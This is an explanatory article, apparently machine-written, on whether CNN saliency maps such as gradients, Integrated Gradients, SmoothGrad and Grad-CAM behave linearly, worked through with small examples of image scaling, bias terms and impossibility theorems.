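# Do CNN saliency maps behave non-linearly, and how far can they be trusted?

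## What is a saliency map, and what would it mean for one to be linear?

A saliency map is an array the size of an image that scores each pixel's importance to one output of a neural network. It is usually shown as a heatmap over the image, with high scores in bright colors. An attribution method produces such maps from a network and an input. If a classifier labels a medical scan as diseased, the hope is that a map will show the doctor which part of the scan led to the label, or show an engineer that the network relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still builds much of its survey of the field around them.

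A linear model doesn't need an attribution method because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so we can read each input's contribution directly from the sum. Neural networks are not linear, but nearly every attribution method borrows something from the linear case, such as a set of weights or a list of contributions that add up to the output. How much of this holds for a real network depends on how the network turns pixels into scores.

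### From pixels to class scores

The maps in question come mostly from convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph, and passes them through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights across its input. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each grid of weights yields one feature map, which records how strongly a certain pattern occurs at each place. The ReLU function then passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps, either by averaging small blocks or by keeping the largest number in each (max pooling). Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, write one layer as

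$$F_l(x) = \psi_l\big(\phi_l(W_l F_{l-1}(x) + b_l)\big),$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights, $b_l$ the biases, $\phi_l$ is the ReLU and $\psi_l$ the pooling. Convolution fits this formula because it amounts to multiplication by a large matrix. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, a rescaling step that adds constants of its own, and these count as biases too.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $S_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$.

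Without the ReLUs and max pooling, any number of layers would reduce to a single formula, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. With them, a network still computes a formula of this kind around almost any image, but $w$ and $b$ depend on which ReLUs are on. A linear region is a set of inputs that share one such formula.

### The saliency map of 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the linear model as their starting point. If the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ were $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A CNN has no single set of weights of this sort. Near one particular image $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a linear function:

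$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Backpropagation, which is also used to get gradients during training, computes $w$ in one backward pass. Simonyan and his co-authors arranged its entries in the shape of the image, took the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. They published maps averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, so even these first examples were not raw derivatives at a single point.

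Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps by using them to locate objects. Their network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, with no information about where the objects were. They combined each map with a colour-based segmentation program, drew a box around the result, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error was 46.4%. The winner, whose system learned from location labels, had an error of 29.9%. This is decent evidence that the gradient carries information about an object's position, but much weaker evidence about individual pixels, since the segmentation program filled in whatever the map had missed.

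Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit rather than the softmax probability. A probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason for a companion experiment, in which they generated images that score highly for a class, but it also applies to saliency maps. The gradient of $\log P_c$ is $\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$, so a map of the (log) probability mixes in the map of every other class.

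### The methods that followed

Let $w(x)$ be the input gradient at the image $x$, which is the derivative of the chosen logit $S$ with respect to each pixel. Most later methods process this gradient further.

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient pixel by pixel with the image, giving $x \odot w(x)$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and reports that it was first meant to make maps sharper. The product does look sharper, though some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. The method can also miss pixels that matter. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero encodes black, every pixel of the ball scores zero, even when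 the classifier has correctly recognised the ball.

Integrated Gradients (IG), from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference image that is often black. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

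In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The extra computation provides completeness, which means that the pixel scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. Averaging along a path also helps with saturation, where the output flattens near an input and the gradient becomes small even for features that matter.

SmoothGrad averages over the neighbourhood of the image. Smilkov and his co-authors add random noise $g_k$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $n$ copies of the image and take the mean of their maps:

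$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w(x + g_k).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" averages the saliency maps of noisy copies of an image. It reports that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked best for most images, and that using more than 50 copies made little difference. The evaluation was visual because there was no agreed measure of a map's quality. The same averaging can also smooth maps made by other methods.

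*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Suppose three ReLUs receive the inputs 2, 3 and −1 in the forward pass and the signals 0.4, −0.5 and 0.7 in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the third signal, because that ReLU was off, and passes on 0.4, −0.5 and 0. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the negative signal and passes on 0.4, 0 and 0. The resulting images are crisp, but they are not derivatives of anything the network computes, and *Striving for Simplicity* calls the result an "imputed version" of the gradient. The method later failed the randomisation checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

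Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$, which has $Z$ positions, and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

For the networks of that time, the map $L$ had only 14 × 14 cells, which software then enlarged to cover the image. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of the layers above. This is exact when only average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last convolution. In that design, $\alpha_k$ equals the weight of feature map $k$ up to a constant factor, and the map before its final ReLU divides the class score among image regions. For other designs, Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, sees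 no simple theoretical justification for the averaging step, only that it works.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. At each layer, the method splits each neuron's share among its inputs so that the total stays the same.

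### Linear in the model, or linear in the image

The word "linear" has at least three meanings in this literature, and only two of them concern the image.

The first is linearity in the model. Write $A(F, x)$ for the map of a network $F$ at the image $x$. An attribution method is linear in the model if

$$A(\lambda F + \mu G,\, x) = \lambda A(F, x) + \mu A(G, x)$$

for any two networks $F$ and $G$ and any numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Sundararajan and colleagues made this one of their axioms, and it has aged well. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity alone among the earlier axioms. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves a version of it for a new method and sees its practical interest mainly in ensembles, where several networks contribute to one weighted output. The axiom also covers the difference between two logits,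 which decides whether a network prefers "cat" to "dog".

The input gradient, gradient × input and IG all satisfy the axiom, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. The maps people see often break it, because they have been processed for display in non-linear ways, such as taking absolute values. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 3 for the cat logit and −2 for the dog logit. The gradient of the difference is 5, but the difference between the absolute values is 1. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two classes by scaling each to run from 0 to 1 and then subtracting. This scaling is also non-linear, so the result is not the map of the logit difference. Guided Backpropagation breaks the axiom before any display step. For $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at a positive $x$, its map is 1. For $-F$, the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, which the method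 discards, so the map is 0 where the axiom requires −1. The final ReLU in Grad-CAM also breaks the axiom by discarding negative values.

A method can satisfy this axiom even on a highly non-linear network. The other two meanings describe how the map changes when the image changes and the network stays fixed. Homogeneity requires that $A(F, \alpha x) = \alpha A(F, x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, so doubling all pixel values doubles all scores. (For methods with a baseline, Hesse and colleagues scale the baseline along with the image.) Additivity requires that $A(F, x + y) = A(F, x) + A(F, y)$, so the map of two superimposed images is the sum of their separate maps. Homogeneity does not imply additivity. For example, doubling a ReLU's input always doubles its output, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, while ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

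### The linear reference case

The model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ shows what each method returns when there is nothing non-linear to explain.

| Method | Map at the image $x$ | Map when $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $w(x)$ | $w$ |
| Gradient × input | $x \odot w(x)$ | $w \odot x$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x - x')\ \odot$ the mean of $w$ along the path | $w \odot (x - x')$ |
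| SmoothGrad | mean of $w(x + g_k)$ | $w$ |
| Guided Backpropagation | gradient without negative signals at ReLUs | $w$, since there are no ReLUs |
| Grad-CAM | weighted sum of feature maps | undefined without a convolutional layer |

When a model is linear, its gradient map is $w$ for every image. This map is neither homogeneous nor additive. For example, doubling the image does not change it. A constant gradient map is therefore what linear behaviour looks like, and a map that does not grow with the image does not indicate a problem. For the same model, gradient × input is both homogeneous and additive.

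A saliency map can behave linearly without fully accounting for the decision, even when the model is only a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias. Take $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 3$ and a two-pixel image $x = (1, 4)$. The score is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1, the gradient map is (2, −1), and gradient × input is (2, −4). If we double the image, gradient × input doubles to (4, −8), as homogeneity requires, but the score goes from 1 to −1. If the rival class has a constant score of 0, the decision has flipped, yet a heatmap rescaled for display would look the same in both cases. Gradient × input accounts for $w \cdot x$ but leaves out $b$, which no pixel contributes. Bach and colleagues consider a decomposition that gives each of the $V$ pixels an equal part of the bias, so that pixel $i$ scores $b/V + w_i x_i$. Those scores add up to the output, but they are no longer homogeneous.

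Linearity also doesn't settle which map is right. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a fund whose capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient ranks the second investment far ahead, so an extra dollar should go there. Gradient × input ranks the first ahead, because it contributes \$105,000 of the final capital against \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the local effect of a small change, while gradient × input measures what Ancona and colleagues call global contributions, relative to a baseline of zero.

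In a real network, the fixed $w$ becomes $w(x)$, so the degree of non-linearity depends on how much $w(x)$ changes with $x$. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for gradient × input, IG and three related methods, summing pixels' attributions predicts the effect of deleting those pixels, for every set of pixels, only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five methods agree. Ancona and colleagues then tested real networks by setting random groups of inputs to zero and correlating the drop in the output score with the summed attributions. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect for nearly every group size. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of a pixel's contribution wrong. The test itself may account for some of these errors. Sundararajan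 and colleagues point out that, in deletion tests generally, the score may drop simply because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels.

Sarpong and Commey give a simple example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1, which is also correct because only the second input differs from the baseline. The gradient and gradient × input are both (1, 1), so the gradient × input scores add up to twice the output. Doubling both inputs quadruples these scores. The gradient exactly describes the effect of a tiny change to either input at (1, 1), but gradient × input does not correctly divide the output between the inputs. For networks with millions of weights, we also need to know how far saliency maps depart from the linear case, and whether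 that makes them wrong or just limits them to describing small changes in the input.

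## In theory, what happens to a saliency map when the image is scaled?

Scaling an image here means multiplying every pixel value by the same positive factor $\alpha$, which changes the contrast but leaves every edge and shape in place. In a linear model without a bias, this multiplies the gradient × input map by $\alpha$ and leaves the gradient map unchanged. The same is true of ReLU networks without biases. If a ReLU network has biases, scaling can change a map completely, even when the input has only two pixels.

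The scaling factor multiplies the numbers the network receives. Image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from each pixel first, so zero means that colour, not black. When Hesse and colleagues multiply such an image by 0.3, it fades towards a flat average colour. Dimming the original photograph to 30% would scale the inputs in the same way but also shift each one by a constant, and the results below do not cover that shift.

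### A patchwork of linear formulas

At any given image, each ReLU in a network is either on or off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, call the full list of these states the activation pattern. Once we fix the pattern, the ReLUs of layer $l$ amount to multiplication by a diagonal matrix $D_l$, with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The whole network then collapses into one formula:

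$$f(x) = w \cdot x + c, \qquad w^T = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where $c$ collects everything that the biases contribute on the way. Max pooling fits the same scheme, because with a fixed choice of the largest entry it is also a matrix of zeros and ones.

While the activation pattern stays the same, so does $w$, so every image in a linear region has the same gradient map. At the border of the region, a ReLU switches on or off, which changes an entry of $D_l$ and makes $w$ jump. The output stays continuous because a ReLU outputs zero at the moment it switches. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) defines the borders as the places where the gradient is discontinuous. Gradient × input varies gradually with $x$ inside a region and also jumps at the border.

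Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in use, which lead to different counts. One of their examples, a small network that computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$, has seven activation patterns but only three different formulas. The input gradient depends only on the formula, whereas Guided Backpropagation can change with the pattern even when the formula stays the same. For example, we can build $f(x) = x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose gradient is 1 on both sides of zero. Guided Backpropagation gives 1 for positive $x$ but 0 for negative $x$, where it discards the signal of −1 that reaches the active ReLU.

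Nobody can map all the regions of a large network. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them exactly is intractable, under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. Scaling is easier to analyse because all multiples of an image lie on a single line, and one can find every border along a line by working through the layers in order.

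### Networks without biases

Suppose that every bias is zero, and multiply the image by $\alpha$. The first layer's sums $W_1 x$ become $\alpha W_1 x$. Their signs do not change, so the same ReLUs are on, and their outputs grow by the factor $\alpha$. Average pooling and max pooling pass the factor on. The next layer receives its old input times $\alpha$, and the argument repeats up to the logit:

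$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0.$$

Multiplying $x$ by any $\alpha > 0$ leaves the activation pattern unchanged, so each region is a cone that contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. The gradient map therefore does not change either, and $w(\alpha x) = w(x)$. The constant $c$ is zero in every region, so $f(x) = w(x) \cdot x$. Gradient × input is therefore complete, and at the scaled image it equals $\alpha x \odot w(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(x \odot w(x))$.

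IG with a zero baseline gives the same map as gradient × input. The straight path from zero to $x$ consists of scaled copies of $x$, which all have the gradient $w(x)$, so the average gradient along the path is $w(x)$ and IG equals $x \odot w(x)$. Hesse and colleagues proved more generally that if $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ for some $k \ge 1$, then IG with a zero baseline is gradient × input divided by $k$. The product $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$, which is why gradient × input was twice IG in Sarpong and Commey's example.

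The other methods follow from the same argument:

| Method | Map of $\alpha x$ in a ReLU network without biases |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | same as for $x$ |
| Guided Backpropagation | same as for $x$ |
| Gradient × input | map of $x$ times $\alpha$ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | map of $x$ times $\alpha$ |
| Grad-CAM (from the logit) | map of $x$ times $\alpha$ |
| SmoothGrad | map of $x$ with noise $\sigma/\alpha$ in place of $\sigma$ |

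After the usual rescaling for display, the first five heatmaps look identical at every contrast. SmoothGrad's heatmap can change if its noise level $\sigma$ is fixed. Since $w(\alpha x + g) = w(x + g/\alpha)$, raising the contrast then has the same effect as lowering the noise. If the user instead sets $\sigma$ as a share of the image's pixel range, the noise grows with the contrast and the map stays the same.

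These results cover a large family of networks. According to Hesse and colleagues, the networks can use ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of zeroing them), average and max pooling, and skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward to later layers. AlexNet, VGG and a variant of ResNet, all standard image classifiers, qualify once we remove their biases, which reduces their accuracy only slightly. The results require $\alpha$ to be positive because a photographic negative, $-x$, reverses the sign of every sum in the first layer, which switches on the ReLUs that were off and can produce an unrelated map.

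In a bias-free ReLU network, gradient × input and IG are homogeneous but not additive. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with images $x = (1, 0)$ and $y = (0, 2)$. At $x$ the ReLU is on, the gradient is (1, −1) and gradient × input is (1, 0). At $y$ the ReLU is off and both maps are (0, 0). The two gradient × input maps therefore sum to (1, 0), but the map at the superimposed image (1, 2) is (0, 0), because adding $y$ turns the ReLU off and suppresses the evidence in $x$. IG gives the same numbers because the network has no biases. Additivity does hold for two images with the same activation pattern, because their sum also has that pattern in a bias-free network.

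### What softmax changes

All of this concerns logits. In a bias-free network, the probability of class $c$ at the scaled image is

$$P_c(\alpha x) = \frac{e^{\alpha S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha S_k(x)}}.$$

The ranking of the classes does not depend on $\alpha$, but the probabilities do. A large $\alpha$ pushes the top class's probability towards 1, and an $\alpha$ near zero makes all classes almost equally likely. Hesse and colleagues' claim that the softmax output of such a network is invariant to contrast is therefore true only of the predicted class.

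A map of the probability changes as well. The formula that Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive for its gradient amounts to

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

Scaling the image changes the weights $P_k$ but not the gradients $\nabla S_k$. With two classes, the sum has only one difference, so the map keeps its pattern and only its strength, $P_1 P_2$, changes. If the two logits differ by 2, doubling the image lowers $P_1 P_2$ from about 0.105 to 0.018. With three or more classes, the pattern usually changes too. As the contrast of a picture of a cat increases, the weight among the rival classes shifts to the runner-up, for example "dog", and the map approaches a comparison of "cat" with that class. As the contrast falls towards zero, the map approaches a comparison of "cat"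 with the average of all classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM before its final ReLU.

This is a reason to compute maps from logits when comparing images at different contrasts, but not necessarily in other cases. Lerma and Lucas prefer softmax scores for IG because two networks with identical probabilities can have different logit gradients.

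### How a bias moves the borders

When the image $x$ is scaled by $\alpha$, a first-layer ReLU with weights $v$ and bias $\beta$ receives $\alpha\, v \cdot x + \beta$. If $v \cdot x$ and $\beta$ have opposite signs, the ReLU switches on or off at $\alpha = -\beta / (v \cdot x)$. Whether it is on depends on the sign of $\beta$ at low contrast and on the sign of $v \cdot x$ at high contrast. Each switch can move the image into another linear region.

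Two pixels are enough to show how much this can matter. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

If both pixels are below 1, both ReLUs are off and $f = x_1$. If both are above 1, then $f = x_1 - (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) = x_2$. Now take a uniform image $(t, t)$ and raise $t$. The output is $f(t, t) = t$ throughout, so along this ray the network looks perfectly linear. The maps do not:

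| Image | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | IG from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (1.6, 1.6) | 1.6 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (1, 0.6) |

Doubling the image moves the whole gradient from the first pixel to the second, and gradient × input moves with it. The IG path to (1.6, 1.6) crosses both regions. Up to (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), which adds 1 to the first pixel's score. From there it is (0, 1), which adds 0.6 to the second pixel's score. A homogeneous method would return (1.6, 0). The scores in the last two columns add up to the output in both rows, so neither the output nor a completeness check would reveal that the maps had changed.

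IG changes more gently than the other two. With a zero baseline, a change of variable in its integral gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\alpha x) = x_i \int_0^{\alpha} w_i(s x)\, ds.$$

As the contrast rises, IG adds the gradient at each new contrast, times the pixel, to a running total, so it never jumps when we scale an image. When the image is scaled from just below (1, 1) to just above it, gradient × input jumps from nearly (1, 0) to nearly (0, 1), while IG stays close to (1, 0). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) first presented IG in these terms in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, as a sum of gradients over copies of the image at every contrast from zero up to the original. They did this because they had found that a trained network's output often saturates as the contrast rises.

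A general rule describes what scaling does to a network with biases. If we multiply both the image and all the biases by $\alpha$, every sum in the network grows by $\alpha$, just as in the bias-free case. Writing $f(x; b)$ for the network with the biases $b$, we get $f(\alpha x; \alpha b) = \alpha f(x; b)$, and therefore

$$f(\alpha x;\, b) = \alpha\, f(x;\, b/\alpha), \qquad w(\alpha x;\, b) = w(x;\, b/\alpha).$$

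Raising the contrast has the same effect on the gradient map as shrinking the biases. At very high contrast, the map becomes the one the network would give without biases, unless the image lies exactly on a border of that bias-free network. At very low contrast, the biases dominate, and the map becomes that of a region next to the zero image. In the two-pixel example, deleting the biases leaves $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which equals $x_2$ for positive pixels. Its gradient there is (0, 1), which matches the original network's gradient at every $t$ above 1.

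Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons, far below the exponential number that some specially built networks reach. They also counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image, which are the lines that scaling follows. In small fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the number of regions along an entire line was about equal to the number of neurons before training and stayed within a small factor of that during training. Hanin and Rolnick gave the untrained networks tiny random biases, because without biases a line through the origin would have at most one border, at the origin itself. These counts don't measure how much the gradient changes at each border, so they can't show whether a map would look different after a hundred borders.

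### Dividing the output between pixels and biases

In the two-pixel example, gradient × input added up to the output at both points. That was luck. At (1.6, 0.8) the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so $f = 1$ and the gradient is (0, 0). Gradient × input is blank although the output is not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the missing part by treating each bias as one more input. The network is then homogeneous in the image and the biases together, as in the rule above, and differentiating $f(\alpha x; \alpha b) = \alpha f(x; b)$ with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

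$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

The first term is the sum of the gradient × input scores. The second is the constant $c$ of the current region, split into one part per bias. At (1.6, 0.8), the first ReLU's bias contributes 1, which is the entire output. At (1.6, 1.6), the two biases contribute 1 and −1, which cancel, so gradient × input happened to be complete there.

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proved the same decomposition and pointed out that the bias term changes only when the image enters another region. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the constants from batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases. In *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues derived the decomposition by fixing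 every on/off decision to its value for one image. They then split the bias term by layer and found that it supplied most of the class score in the ImageNet classifiers they tried.

Srinivas and Fleuret's full gradient consists of the input gradient and the separate bias terms. Together they account for the output exactly. The function determines the total credit given to the biases, but how that credit is divided among them depends on how the network is written. For one pixel, $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ are the same function. At $x = 2$ both output 1 with a gradient of zero, so the biases must account for all of the output. In the first version the credit goes to the bias inside the ReLU, and in the second it goes to the constant outside.

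The full gradient also isn't an image, so Srinivas and Fleuret display it with a method called FullGrad. In a convolutional layer, each filter applies its bias at every position, so its bias terms form a map that can be laid over the picture. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these maps and of gradient × input, rescales each one, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them together. The resulting map no longer sums to the output, and it leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

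### Why one map cannot have both properties

FullGrad's loss of exactness is an example of a general limit. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can have both weak dependence and completeness, two desirable properties, for piecewise linear functions in general. A map has weak dependence if it is constant within each linear region and depends only on that region's $w$ and $c$, as the input gradient does.

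If completeness means that the scores add up to the output, it conflicts with constant scores, because their sum is constant while the output usually varies across the region. Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem uses a looser definition, which requires only that some fixed rule $\phi$ recovers the output from the map and the image together. By this definition, the input gradient is complete for the model $w \cdot x$, since $\phi$ can multiply the map by the image and add up the products.

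Even so, the two properties conflict when the formulas include constants. For an image with $D$ numbers, a map has $D$ entries, but the formula $w \cdot x + c$ has $D + 1$ parameters, so two different formulas, $(w, c)$ and $(w', c')$, must share a map. For any image in the region, the rule $\phi$ has the same map and image as inputs under both formulas, so it returns the same output. Completeness then requires $w \cdot x + c = w' \cdot x + c'$ for every $x$ in the region, which is possible only if the two formulas are identical. This contradicts the assumption that they are different.

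The counting step relies on the unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with $w$ and $c$. Without continuity, one could hide the extra number in the decimal places of the others. A heatmap built that way would be useless to look at, so the theorem still covers any method people would want to use.

Adding a baseline does not help in general. The rule can then also use the baseline's map, and it has to recover only the difference between the two outputs, but this difference contains the constants of both regions, which the maps do not determine. Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions. The constants are all zero in a bias-free network, and they cancel if the image and the baseline lie in the same region.

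### When Integrated Gradients reverses a ranking

IG is complete, so it has to vary within a region. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both pixels are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). All three images lie in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. Yet the second pixel scores higher at the first point, the two tie at the second, and the first pixel scores higher only at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call the results at the first two points counter-intuitive.

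Their function is zero everywhere else, so it has sudden jumps that no ReLU network could produce. This is easy to repair. The function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

agrees with theirs in both regions and gives the same IG scores at all three points, so the reversal can happen in a real network.

In the repaired version, each pixel's IG score equals the drop in output when that pixel is set to zero. At (4, 4), setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output from 16 to 6, a drop of 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 6. At (1.5, 1.5), the drops are 2.5 and 3.5. The second pixel accounts for more of the output than the first in the dim image and less in the bright one, because its effect is steep at first and then levels off. The IG scores also match the drops in the earlier example at (1.6, 1.6), where removing the first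 pixel lowers the output by 1 and removing the second lowers it by 0.6. Gradient × input gives (0, 1.6) there, which is wrong for both pixels.

So the reversal is not an error if we want to know why the output differs from its value at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG for this purpose. They compare it to assigning blame, where we judge a cause against what would have happened without it. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies if we want to know how a small change to the current image would affect the output. At (1.6, 1.6), the first pixel has the higher IG score, but changing it slightly does not affect the output.

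*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this second use of IG, inferring how a model behaves near an image, has no better guarantee than random guessing for sufficiently flexible classes of models, including ordinary neural networks. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that a feature which contributes a separate term to a sum is scored on that term alone. The proof keeps the model fixed near the image and changes it on the way to the baseline, which can give the score any value. Our example shows the same effect. Near (1.6, 1.6) it is identical to the function $x_2$, but IG gives (1, 0.6) for our example and (0, 1.6) for $x_2$.

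The same paper proves that the gradient always separates a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that is nearly insensitive, if the change to that feature is small enough. This restriction matters in practice. When Bilodeau and colleagues varied single pixels by up to a tenth of their range in trained image classifiers, the gradient also did about as well as guessing.

Like IG scores, marginal feature attributions can vary where the model's output is constant. These scores compare a prediction with averages over other data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) applies them to a single ReLU of a linear function. The output is constant on half of the unit square, but the scores there still change from point to point.

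IG also does not always match the effect of removing a pixel. It did above because each pixel contributed separately to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). IG gives the first pixel a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, although setting either one to zero would make the output zero. Shapley–Shubik, a related method from economics, gives each pixel ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. For positive pixels, this function equals $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is a network without biases. Scaling the image therefore never changes the ranking, and IG and gradient × input agree at every contrast, but both still give the second pixel a score of zero.

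## What happens to the saliency maps of trained networks when images are scaled?

Scaling an image considerably changes the saliency maps of most trained classifiers. As the contrast increases from zero, the class score usually rises early and then levels off, and the pixels that matter most during the rise often do not have the largest gradients once the score has levelled off. The exception is networks trained without biases, whose maps keep the same pattern at every contrast, as the theory predicts.

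### Fading a photograph to black

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took 30 randomly chosen images, multiplied all the pixels of each by a factor $\alpha$, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and recorded the softmax score of the class that GoogLeNet gave the original. The score flattened for every image, and for most it was already close to its final value by about $\alpha = 0.2$, a fifth of the original brightness.

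Softmax flattens any score that approaches 1, so this could have been an artefact of the last step. But scores that ended well below 1 flattened too, and so did the logits. In a bias-free network with black as its zero, a logit would instead rise in a straight line all the way to the original image. The layers inside GoogLeNet also saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues compared each layer's activations for the dimmed image with those for the original, and both of their distance measures levelled off as $\alpha$ rose. In the deepest layer they plotted, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance was below 0.01 for every $\alpha$ above 0.6. (Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the activations. It would be zero at every contrast in a bias-free network, so the flattening of the ordinary distance is the better evidence of saturation.)

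GoogLeNet gave a photograph of a reflex camera a score of 0.994 for "reflex camera", but the gradient map at full brightness mostly highlighted areas to the left of the camera and above it. At low $\alpha$, the brightest pixels of the map were on the camera, and as $\alpha$ rose, the region above the camera gained importance. To find out whether GoogLeNet needed the surroundings, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the areas to the left and above. The score rose slightly, to 0.997, and most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera.

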